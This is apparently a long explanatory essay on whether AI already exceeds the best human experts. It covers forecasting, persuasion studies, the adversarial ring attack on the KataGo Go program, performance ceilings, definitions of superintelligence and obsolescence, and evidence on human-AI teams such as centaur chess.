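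On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptographers come to trust a method when many people have tried and failed to break it, so finding a new flaw in a method that people rely on is a considerable achievement. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record.

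The companies don't name the algorithms or say how much the models did by themselves, and they are keeping their methods secret. Their statement is good evidence that people with AI have outdone earlier cryptographers, but it is unknown whether AI could have done it alone.

The division of labour is clearer for historical ciphers, where people pick a text and a general-purpose model does most of the decoding. AFP reported in October 2026 that an engineer, Carter Church, had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September. Everyone who had tried these ciphers before had failed, but probably only a few people had worked hard on any one of them, so the best human effort was easier to beat.

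Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts storms without a forecaster's help, though it depends on weather data that people and instruments collect. According to AFP in November 2026, its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, compared its forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center's official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent five days ahead, and their strength about as well.

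The center's forecasters use AI models themselves and rank this one among their best tools. AI alone therefore predicted storm paths better than experts who could consult AI. The comparison covers only part of one season, which is too few storms to be sure how large the lead is. Forecasters still decide what to tell the public, which involves more than predicting a storm's path.

### Where people are still ahead

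AI has done much worse at ordinary housework than at number theory. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, AI systems controlled a simulated robot through 50 household tasks. The winning team, Larchenko and colleagues, reported a score of 26 per cent, which included partial credit for unfinished tasks. Human operators had steered the same simulated robot through thousands of successful demonstrations, so the AI's low score was not due to the robot's body.

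Newer systems have probably improved on that score. But even *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a March 2026 Noahpinion article by the economist Noah Smith, treats highly capable robots as something AI still lacks.

Driverless cars do well on average but can fail in situations that a learner driver would handle. According to Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles than comparable human drivers. That month California barred them from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

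Both facts can be true because closures are rare and most miles are routine. The crash figure compares the cars with ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show that they drive better than the best drivers.

Long projects are difficult for AI partly because clients leave so much unsaid. A couple may not think to tell their wedding planner that two uncles aren't on speaking terms and need separate tables. Even on the Remote Labor Index, where freelance projects come with a written brief, the best agent matched the professional on only about one project in six. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that AI models might keep solving the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

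Some scientific problems are also hard to state. Physicists haven't agreed on what they would need to prove to unify quantum mechanics with gravity. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Vishnu Jejjala points out that for Yang–Mills the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer line by line. There is no comparable way to check whether someone has chosen the right physical principles.

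His colleague Kevin Goldstein expects the best mathematicians and theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, but thinks a theory of quantum gravity is unlikely soon. In his view, the main obstacle is that experiments can't easily reach the energies involved, which would be a problem for even a cleverer theorist, human or machine.

### How a superhuman Go program loses to an amateur

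KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any human champion in normal games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which moves led to wins. It eventually won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won about 72 per cent when KataGo used vastly more computing per move.

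The adversary is generally bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. It wins by exploiting one weakness in KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary first lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and it loses so many stones that it loses the game.

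A likely reason is that KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Neither side had much reason to build such rings, so the program got little practice at judging them.

People can use the trick too. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

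The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained a new adversary against each one.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add examples of the attack to its training | 91 per cent |
| Researchers train attackers and defender against each other for nine rounds | 81 per cent |
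| Researchers train a Go program with a different kind of neural network | 78 per cent |

The defences worked against some of the old attacks, but most of the new adversaries found another version of the same ring strategy.

### On average, or against a determined opponent?

Whether KataGo outperforms people at Go depends on what its opponents know. Suppose it wins 99.9 per cent of ordinary games but only 3 per cent against players who know a trick for beating it. If one opponent in a hundred knows the trick, KataGo still wins about 99 per cent of its games. If 60 in a hundred know it, it wins only about 42 per cent. Its average score therefore depends on the mix of opponents as well as on the program, and that mix can change quickly once somebody publishes a winning strategy.

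The adversary had an arguably unfair advantage over KataGo, because it could practise against an exact copy of the program. No human champion has ever faced an opponent with that advantage, and such an opponent might find blind spots in people as well. This objection is less convincing for Pelrine, who won with a simple plan that a competent human player would see coming. A person who lost to it once would also be on guard in the next game, whereas a fixed program makes the same mistake until somebody retrains it.

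The right standard depends on whether anyone is trying to make the system fail. Hurricane forecasting involves no opponent, so average accuracy is a fair measure, perhaps with extra weight on the most destructive storms. A correct proof stays correct however hard people attack it. But lawyers, negotiators and security engineers face opponents who look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. In those fields, a system that beats every expert in ordinary tests could still lose regularly to a mediocre opponent who has studied it, which would make it misleading to call the system better than the best people.

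Driving falls in between. Most road users aren't trying to cause a crash, but cars in a fleet that all run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same road closure.

### Is superintelligence already here?

Smith argues that AI is already superintelligent because it can do things no person can. Before language models, computers had superhuman memory and speed but lacked language, concepts and most kinds of pattern recognition. Language models added these at roughly the human level. The combined system can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, be an expert in every subject at once and work on a proof without sleeping.

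He accepts that people are still better than AI at some tasks, but thinks this doesn't matter much. He says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and rabbits have better hearing, yet nobody concludes that people aren't truly intelligent.

The usual definitions lead to the opposite answer, because a system that far outperforms the best people in practically every field would not fail at five freelance projects in six. Smith himself notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected even AGI to arrive in the future. In a post that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, compared the Riemann proof to a company enriching uranium to 15 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, so the comparison implies that the dangerous stage is still to come, although perhaps soon.

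Most of this disagreement is about how to define superintelligence. Both sides accept that AI can do some things no person can, and that people do other things better. Smith's definition requires roughly human ability in general and far more in some respects, while Bostrom's 1997 definition requires far more than human ability in practically every field. A system with uneven abilities can therefore meet Smith's definition without meeting Bostrom's.

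The comparison with animals does count against a rule that one exception disqualifies a system, because under that rule people would not count as far more intelligent than chimpanzees. But Bostrom's "practically" already allows for exceptions. AI still doesn't meet his definition, because its weaknesses matter more than people's inferior hearing does. One of them is delivering what a client wants, which is most of the job in many professions.

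Smith's examples also depend on comparing AI with one person. A large university has experts in most subjects, so AI's breadth is not superhuman compared with an organisation's, and its remaining advantages are mostly speed and cost.

Some of the disagreement is factual. Smith says that AI's judgement is already about as good as people's, but in Anthropic's TASTE test the best model was clearly worse than researchers at picking the better research proposal. Nobody knows how far skill in mathematics carries over to work that is harder to check. Events have supported Smith on mathematics. He predicted in March that AI would eventually be better at it than Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Tao suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might be proved in 2050, about five weeks before the proof appeared.

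Smith also suspects that people are already close to the best possible performance at judgement, conversation and taste, so AI may never be much better than the wisest humans at choosing a film or a place for lunch. If he is right, no system will far outperform the best people in fields that depend mainly on those abilities, and perhaps none will ever meet Bostrom's definition.

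## How far above the best people can a system be?

Smith's suspicion about films and lunch concerns headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Some definitions require a system to "far" or "greatly" exceed people, which is possible only on tasks with enough headroom, and some tasks have none.

### What sets the ceiling

Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, so even a superintelligence could only draw against a competent opponent. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* (2016) allows for this by requiring a system to be, in every cognitive domain, either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nobody could do better. He adds that a superintelligence determined to win a real game might sabotage its opponent, but that would be success at a different task.

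Chess has a ceiling too, because perfect play exists, but nobody knows how far above people it is. Win rates can't measure a program's lead over people once it always wins, but handicaps can. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a blog post from August 2026, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back in front when programs first beat them, but programs can now give away about 2.4 pawns. The post estimates that three pawns is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. There was a lot of room above the champions, but nobody could have measured it while they were the best players.

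In forecasting, part of the limit is chance. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster would say 70 per cent and have an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better and all of the 0.21 is due to chance. Someone who says 60 per cent would have an expected score of 0.22. A perfect forecaster can therefore improve on that score by only 0.01 on average, although a ten-point error could matter a great deal to a campaign or an investor.

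Missing information also limits forecasts, though better instruments or more reading can sometimes supply it. Even a firm limit may leave room for improvement. Weather forecasts become useless about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, yet Google DeepMind's model improved considerably on official forecasts of hurricane tracks five days ahead.

Other tasks have to wait for experiments. If a drug takes three years to design and twelve to test on patients, an AI that designed it in an afternoon would only cut the total from fifteen years to twelve. But the AI might also pick better candidates. If half of its drugs passed their trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many useful drugs. The pace of experiments therefore limits how soon results arrive more than how much each experiment achieves.

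Mathematics has no known ceiling, because there are always harder theorems to prove. Engineering design has limits in particular cases, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, but nobody knows of a general limit on how good a chip, a bridge or a computer program can be. A system has the most room to be "far" better than the best people in these fields.

### The case that people are already close

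In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that relatively few real-world tasks allow AI to surpass people as it did in chess. Chess rewards fast calculation, which is a human weakness, but they think most work doesn't. They think people are already near the limit in many other fields, where most of the remaining error comes from chance.

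They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks. The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is persuading others to act against their own interests. They admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as limited patience.

Narayanan extended the argument in a July 2026 lecture, which the newsletter AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He thinks a surprising number of tasks resemble weather prediction. On most of the others, he argues, what people have learned and the tools they have limit them more than biology does. A modern engineer would seem superintelligent to someone from the ancient world, though their brains are much the same. Narayanan sees AI as another such tool, so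 he compares AI acting alone with people using AI.

Comparing AI with people who can use AI makes sense for learning what people will be able to achieve. It is less useful for finding out whether AI has surpassed them, since they could copy the AI's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it.

### Forecasting

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that early in 2026 superforecasters still led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, the institute's continuously updated test. The institute estimated that models would catch up in November.

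The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think it was less accurate. However, the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares constantly improving AI with a fixed human baseline.

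A live contest avoids that problem. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Nobody has properly tested AI on forecasts several years ahead, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

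AI also has more trouble with conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters.

The prediction about forecasting has narrowly held so far. AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly pulled ahead. We would expect this if people were near the limit, but also if AI were passing through the human level as it improves.

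The evidence on the limit is indirect. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasts have little room to improve, because the markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for American football and 6 per cent for film revenues. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. In the football data, the markets beat a 50-50 guess by 0.04 Brier points. On the mostly geopolitical questions at Metaculus, professional forecasters beat the equivalent guess by 0.13, so skill evidently matters more there.

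The post also makes three rough estimates of the ceiling, each assuming that AI will improve on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. If a market gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that then happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent, depending on which advance is used. These are guesses, but they suggest that even the best possible AI forecaster could look only modestly better than people.

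### Persuasion

Until recently, the evidence on persuasion supported Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found an average difference between AI and people of 0.02 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though results varied widely between studies.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much stronger human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

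| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments was about 4 points behind the AI.

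The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the AI was no more persuasive than an expert at the same pace, but it counts against their view that speed is irrelevant in most fields.

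In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that tests like this don't settle their prediction, because many people give to charity willingly. Nobody in the study was asked to do anything clearly harmful to themselves, so that prediction remains untested.

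The effects also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so a trusted doctor or a good speaker might do better. Still, the experts clearly fell short of what text can achieve in 15 minutes.

### Small leads and large numbers

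Because errors add up over a long project, small improvements in accuracy can have large effects even when people are already close to perfect at each step. If all 100 steps of a project must be right, a person who gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, with only one percentage point left to gain, will finish about 37 per cent of such projects. A system that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish about 90 per cent.

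Small leads can also compound over repeated decisions. A gambler who wins 540 of 1,000 even-money bets, staking 8 per cent of his money each time, ends with about 25 times what he started with. One who wins 500 with the same stakes loses 96 per cent of his money. Such gains are harder to make in real markets, because large bets move prices and competitors copy good strategies. Hindustan Times reported that the AI forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6 per cent on a $100,000 portfolio in about three months. A developer at a rival firm turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was one of the best returns in the exchange's history and may have been largely luck.

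Speed and low cost matter even when quality can't improve. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a company could afford an expert forecast for every shipment instead of a single one for the annual plan. Speed can also improve quality. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, explains that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour, so it can take fewer shortcuts.

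### What digital systems can and can't do

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow with more computing power:

- They can take in and produce information faster. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, by doing each step more quickly or by doing more steps at once.
- They can hold far more in working memory and memorise far more text.
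- They can move to a different computer, including a faster or more efficient one.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, memories included, and can pause, restore or restart them.
- They can share experience directly, so that what one copy learns can be used to train all the others.

A human surgeon needs years to train a successor, who has to learn from scratch, but a digital surgeon's skills could be copied to every hospital within a day if the hospitals had suitable robots. Running each copy is also likely to get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends continue. A task that needs $1 billion of computing today would then cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

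Copying has limits because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in each copy's error is shared, averaging the answers of a million copies removes only the other half. Digital systems may also use more energy than brains in principle. Genewein and colleagues cite the researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract ideas partly because they communicate slowly. Machines that exchange data easily may have less need to develop such ideas.

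Genewein and colleagues also write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they group its limits into six kinds.

| Limit | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Sending a signal faster than light, or erasing data without using energy |
| Real time | Learning a drug's ten-year effects in a week, unless a simulation is accurate enough |
| Handling matter | Building a power station instantly, or arranging atoms in every conceivable way |
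| Ignorance | Predicting exactly from measurements that are missing or imprecise |
| Computational difficulty | Solving the worst cases of certain puzzles in a practical amount of time |
| Logic | Writing a program that can tell whether any given program will ever finish |

Most of these limits are far above anything people can do, and some are easy to work around. Limits on computation, for instance, often apply only to the worst cases, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to a supernova, which would destroy a fireproof suit even though its heat is finite. Genewein and colleagues admit that they can't tell from their list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

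### Superintelligence as efficiency

Since some tasks have little headroom, Yudkowsky describes superintelligence partly in terms of efficiency, an idea similar to market efficiency in economics. A share price is often wrong, in that the share is worth much more or less six months later. But the price is efficient relative to an ordinary investor, who can't tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. Anyone who could do so reliably would get rich.

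A system's estimates are efficient relative to people if nobody can predict the direction of its errors. In symbols,

E[x − e | I] = 0

where x is the true value, e is the system's estimate and I is everything the person knows, including the estimate. Yudkowsky gives the example of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence might get the number wrong, but nobody should be able to say that it will guess 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it would already have taken that into account.

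Plans can be efficient too. If a system intends to follow plan π₀, no person should be able to find a plan π₁ for which

E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀]

where U measures how well the system's own goals are met. As Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* specifies, the comparison covers only the options that the system actually has. It also depends on knowing the system's goals, because a chess program that is trying to lose will look as if it is blundering.

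Efficiency can be tested even on tasks where nobody could win by much. Suppose an AI gives each of 200 events a 40 per cent chance, and a superforecaster marks all of those forecasts as too low. If about 80 of the events happen, the superforecaster has found no predictable error. If 100 happen, the AI has probably made one, since chance alone would rarely add more than 14. The AI and the superforecaster might have almost identical overall Brier scores in either case. An AI that gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance passes the test, as does a perfect player of noughts and crosses, although neither can outperform the best people.

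Prediction market prices are hard to beat. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat that price after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 would seem to beat it by luck even if all were only as good as the price. AI and superforecasters may therefore perform equally well on these questions partly because both stay close to a price that neither can improve on.

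A market that is efficient on such questions is not a superintelligence, because the definition requires efficiency in every domain. KataGo isn't efficient even at Go, since a person who knows the ring trick can see that its stones are in danger when the program can't detect the danger.

Efficiency is a weaker requirement than "far exceeds" in fields with much room for improvement. A system only slightly better than the best mathematicians could count as efficient if none of them could improve on its work, but it wouldn't be far better than they are. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem by requiring a significant margin wherever the system isn't already optimal. Where nobody knows what optimal performance is, as in forecasting, people can at least check whether anyone can still find a predictable mistake.

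## What would it mean for people to be obsolete?

Someone who can find a mistake in an AI's work is still useful, even if the AI is better at the job overall. People can therefore be worse than a machine without being obsolete. The word "obsolete" means little until someone specifies what people are obsolete for. It has at least six senses, and a claim about each needs its own evidence.

| Sense | What would show it |
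|---|---|
| AI does a task better than people | AI wins a fair comparison with the relevant experts |
| People can't improve the AI's work | AI does as well alone as it does with people's help |
| People aren't worth hiring | Employers choose AI even when people will work for the lowest wage they can live on |
| People can't compete without AI | Firms, armies and individuals that refuse to use AI keep losing to those that use it |
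| AI can carry on without people | AI systems and machines maintain and expand themselves with no human labour |
| People's own lives no longer need their effort | Nothing a person does makes a difference to anything that person cares about |

People can be obsolete in one sense but not in others. An accountant who refuses to use a spreadsheet can't compete with one who uses it, but firms still hire accountants. AI could be better than people at every desk job and still depend on them to mine copper and repair power lines. A retired teacher whom no school would hire may still enjoy gardening, singing in a choir and spending time with grandchildren.

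Whether people are worth hiring depends on wages as well as ability. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "obsolescence regime" for a situation in which people cannot compete without AI. This situation matters mainly because it affects who holds power, and the same is true of AI's ability to carry on without people.

### When people can't improve the AI's work

The human contribution to a piece of work is how much better AI and people do together than the AI does alone:

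contribution = score of AI with people − score of AI alone

Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence, which requires that adding a large group of people to a system increase its general intelligence score by about zero.

Human obsolescence could be a much harder standard to meet than superintelligence measured against the best human experts, because people might use AI to amplify their abilities far into the range of superintelligence. A system would then have to be so good that even these amplified people couldn't improve its work.

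Their other objection was that people would still have to direct the system toward results they find worthwhile. This counts against the word "obsolescence" more than against the definition, which measures only how well the work is done. People could be needed to direct the system without improving its work, just as a restaurant needs customers who don't improve the cooking.

Another problem with the definition is that a general score is an average, so it can hide a large contribution in one field. If people raise the score by 20 points in one of 100 fields and add nothing in the rest, the average rises by only 0.2 points, and most people would call the two averages virtually the same.

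A test of obsolescence that compares an AI's performance with and without people has to let them overrule the system or take over parts of the work. Otherwise, even a bad system would seem to make people obsolete if it ignored all their advice. If people make the results worse, they have used their control badly, since they could have accepted the AI's answers unchanged.

### How a weaker partner can help or do harm

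Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time and a person does so 80 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the AI gets wrong. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent, of the questions, and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent. They disagree on the other 23 per cent. If they settle a share *r* of their disagreements correctly, the team's accuracy is

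0.76 + 0.23 × *r*

| How they settle disagreements | Share settled correctly | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 100 per cent | 99 per cent |
| By always trusting the AI | 83 per cent | 95 per cent |
| By tossing a coin | 50 per cent | 87.5 per cent |
| By always trusting the person | 17 per cent | 80 per cent |

The AI is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, so the team beats the AI alone only if it settles more than about 83 per cent of them correctly. A person who is much worse than the AI could in principle remove four fifths of its errors. But the person is wrong in most of the disagreements, and probably feels sure in many of them.

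It helps to know when the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose it is 99 per cent accurate on nine tenths of the questions and 59 per cent accurate on the rest, for an average of 95 per cent. If it can identify the harder questions and the team uses the person's answers to those, the team will be right about 97 per cent of the time, and the person will have to look at only a tenth of the questions.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements as well documented. But these gains aren't guaranteed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a contest to predict how new ventures would turn out, in which combining the best human forecaster's predictions with the best AI's was no better than using the AI's alone.

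The possible gain also shrinks as AI improves. If the AI in the example were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the person could add at most 0.08 percentage points, and the team would have to settle 99.6 per cent of its disagreements correctly to gain anything. Overlapping errors reduce the possible gain too. A person who gets wrong everything the AI gets wrong can never correct it, however well the team settles disagreements.

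A group of people can outperform an AI that easily outperforms each of them. If seven people are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right about 97 per cent of the time. An AI can therefore be better than every individual and still not meet the definition of human obsolescence, which allows people to work as a large group. Real experts would gain less from voting, because people who trained on the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes.

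### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

The result depended heavily on which one that was. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both of them, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations over the people. Where the AI was better, the team trailed the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same experimental design for two tasks that show the difference:

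| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 per cent | 55 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73 per cent | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |

If errors were independent, the arithmetic above would imply that people settled about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly on the reviews, when they needed 69 per cent to match the AI's score. On the birds, they settled about 86 per cent correctly and needed 61 per cent to match their own unaided score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, people will be worst at correcting AI in the fields where it has become better than they are.

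In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. The results are therefore weak evidence about other arrangements, such as giving each partner the parts of the job it does best. Teams did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or a picture, than on tasks that involved choosing between options. On the creative tasks, they slightly outperformed the better partner working alone, by 0.19 standard deviations, but the lead could be due to chance.

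Most of that research used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, and had AI agents find and read the studies. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces that deficit to 0.20.

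Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can't show whether people improve the AI's work, even if they show that AI improves people's. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of its AI systems are probably well behind those of late 2026.

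Medicine has produced some of the least encouraging results for people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that did better than they did. In another study, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgements, which makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

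Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two studies of clinicians who judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas, with 8,723 judgements in six settings. In every setting, the clinicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. In two of the six, the gain from using AI was small enough to be chance.

Khosravi and Huo also cite a programming benchmark, designed for collaboration, on which people made a large contribution. An AI agent alone solved 0.67 per cent of the problems, people alone solved 18.89 per cent, and the two together solved 31.11 per cent. A perfect judge choosing between their separate attempts could have reached at most 19.56 per cent, the sum of the first two figures. Together, they must therefore have solved problems that neither could solve alone, which the yes-or-no example doesn't allow for. But the agent was extremely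 weak on these problems, so the result doesn't show that people could help an AI that was already better than them.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) gives another favourable case, from Woelfle and colleagues. People and AI together appraised systematic reviews, which summarise the research on a question, with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than either managed alone.

Berger and colleagues argue that most experiments give people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study lasted one session, had about 30 trials and never told people whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, teams performed 0.12 standard deviations better than the better partner alone, compared with 0.17 worse in the rest, although neither figure is clearly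 different from zero.

The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Teams that got both explanations and feedback were 0.30 ahead, while teams that got explanations without feedback were 0.31 behind. This may be because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to see the outcome to learn which explanations to distrust. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap.

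The objection is strong for jobs in which people learn how cases turn out. A radiologist who uses the same program for five years and sees the biopsy results has a much better chance of learning its weaknesses than someone who spends an hour with it. But practice can't help much if the AI's remaining errors look exactly like its correct answers, and developers may replace the program before anyone has learned its weaknesses.

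### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of what people can add to a machine that already plays better than they do. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a program. He drew the first such match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Online "freestyle" tournaments later allowed any mixture of players and computers, and these teams became known as centaurs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won a major freestyle tournament in 2005 against a field that included grandmasters. Skill at ordinary chess helped little in centaur chess, and may even have been a handicap.

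It is harder to say how much the people in centaur teams added. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 centaur performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by programs alone, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Centaurs had 85 of the 100 best performances, ranked by how often they chose the stronger program's top move, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the programs alone.

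In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, the tournament director Arno Nickel (2014) reported that centaurs were leading programs by 53.5 points to 42.5 after 96 games of a later contest, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two equally strong sides would produce a split of wins at least that uneven about one time in ten.

According to Nickel, the people on centaur teams prepared openings, compared the advice of several programs, decided which lines deserved deeper analysis, and chose between moves that a program rated equally. They also used up their teams' time and sometimes entered the wrong move. One privately owned program on very powerful hardware scored evenly against the centaurs, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program finished first and the best centaur came third.

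People were able to contribute for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may use any program. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) says that his world championship win took more than better computers. The new ideas were "computer checked but human inspired", and programs were still poor at long-term plans in positions where the pawns hardly move.

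*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* is a world champion's account of how he used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In one game, the programs of the time favoured a line that led to a draw, and he found a different move whose advantage lay too far ahead for them to calculate. Programs based on neural networks have since made winning this way much harder. He won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

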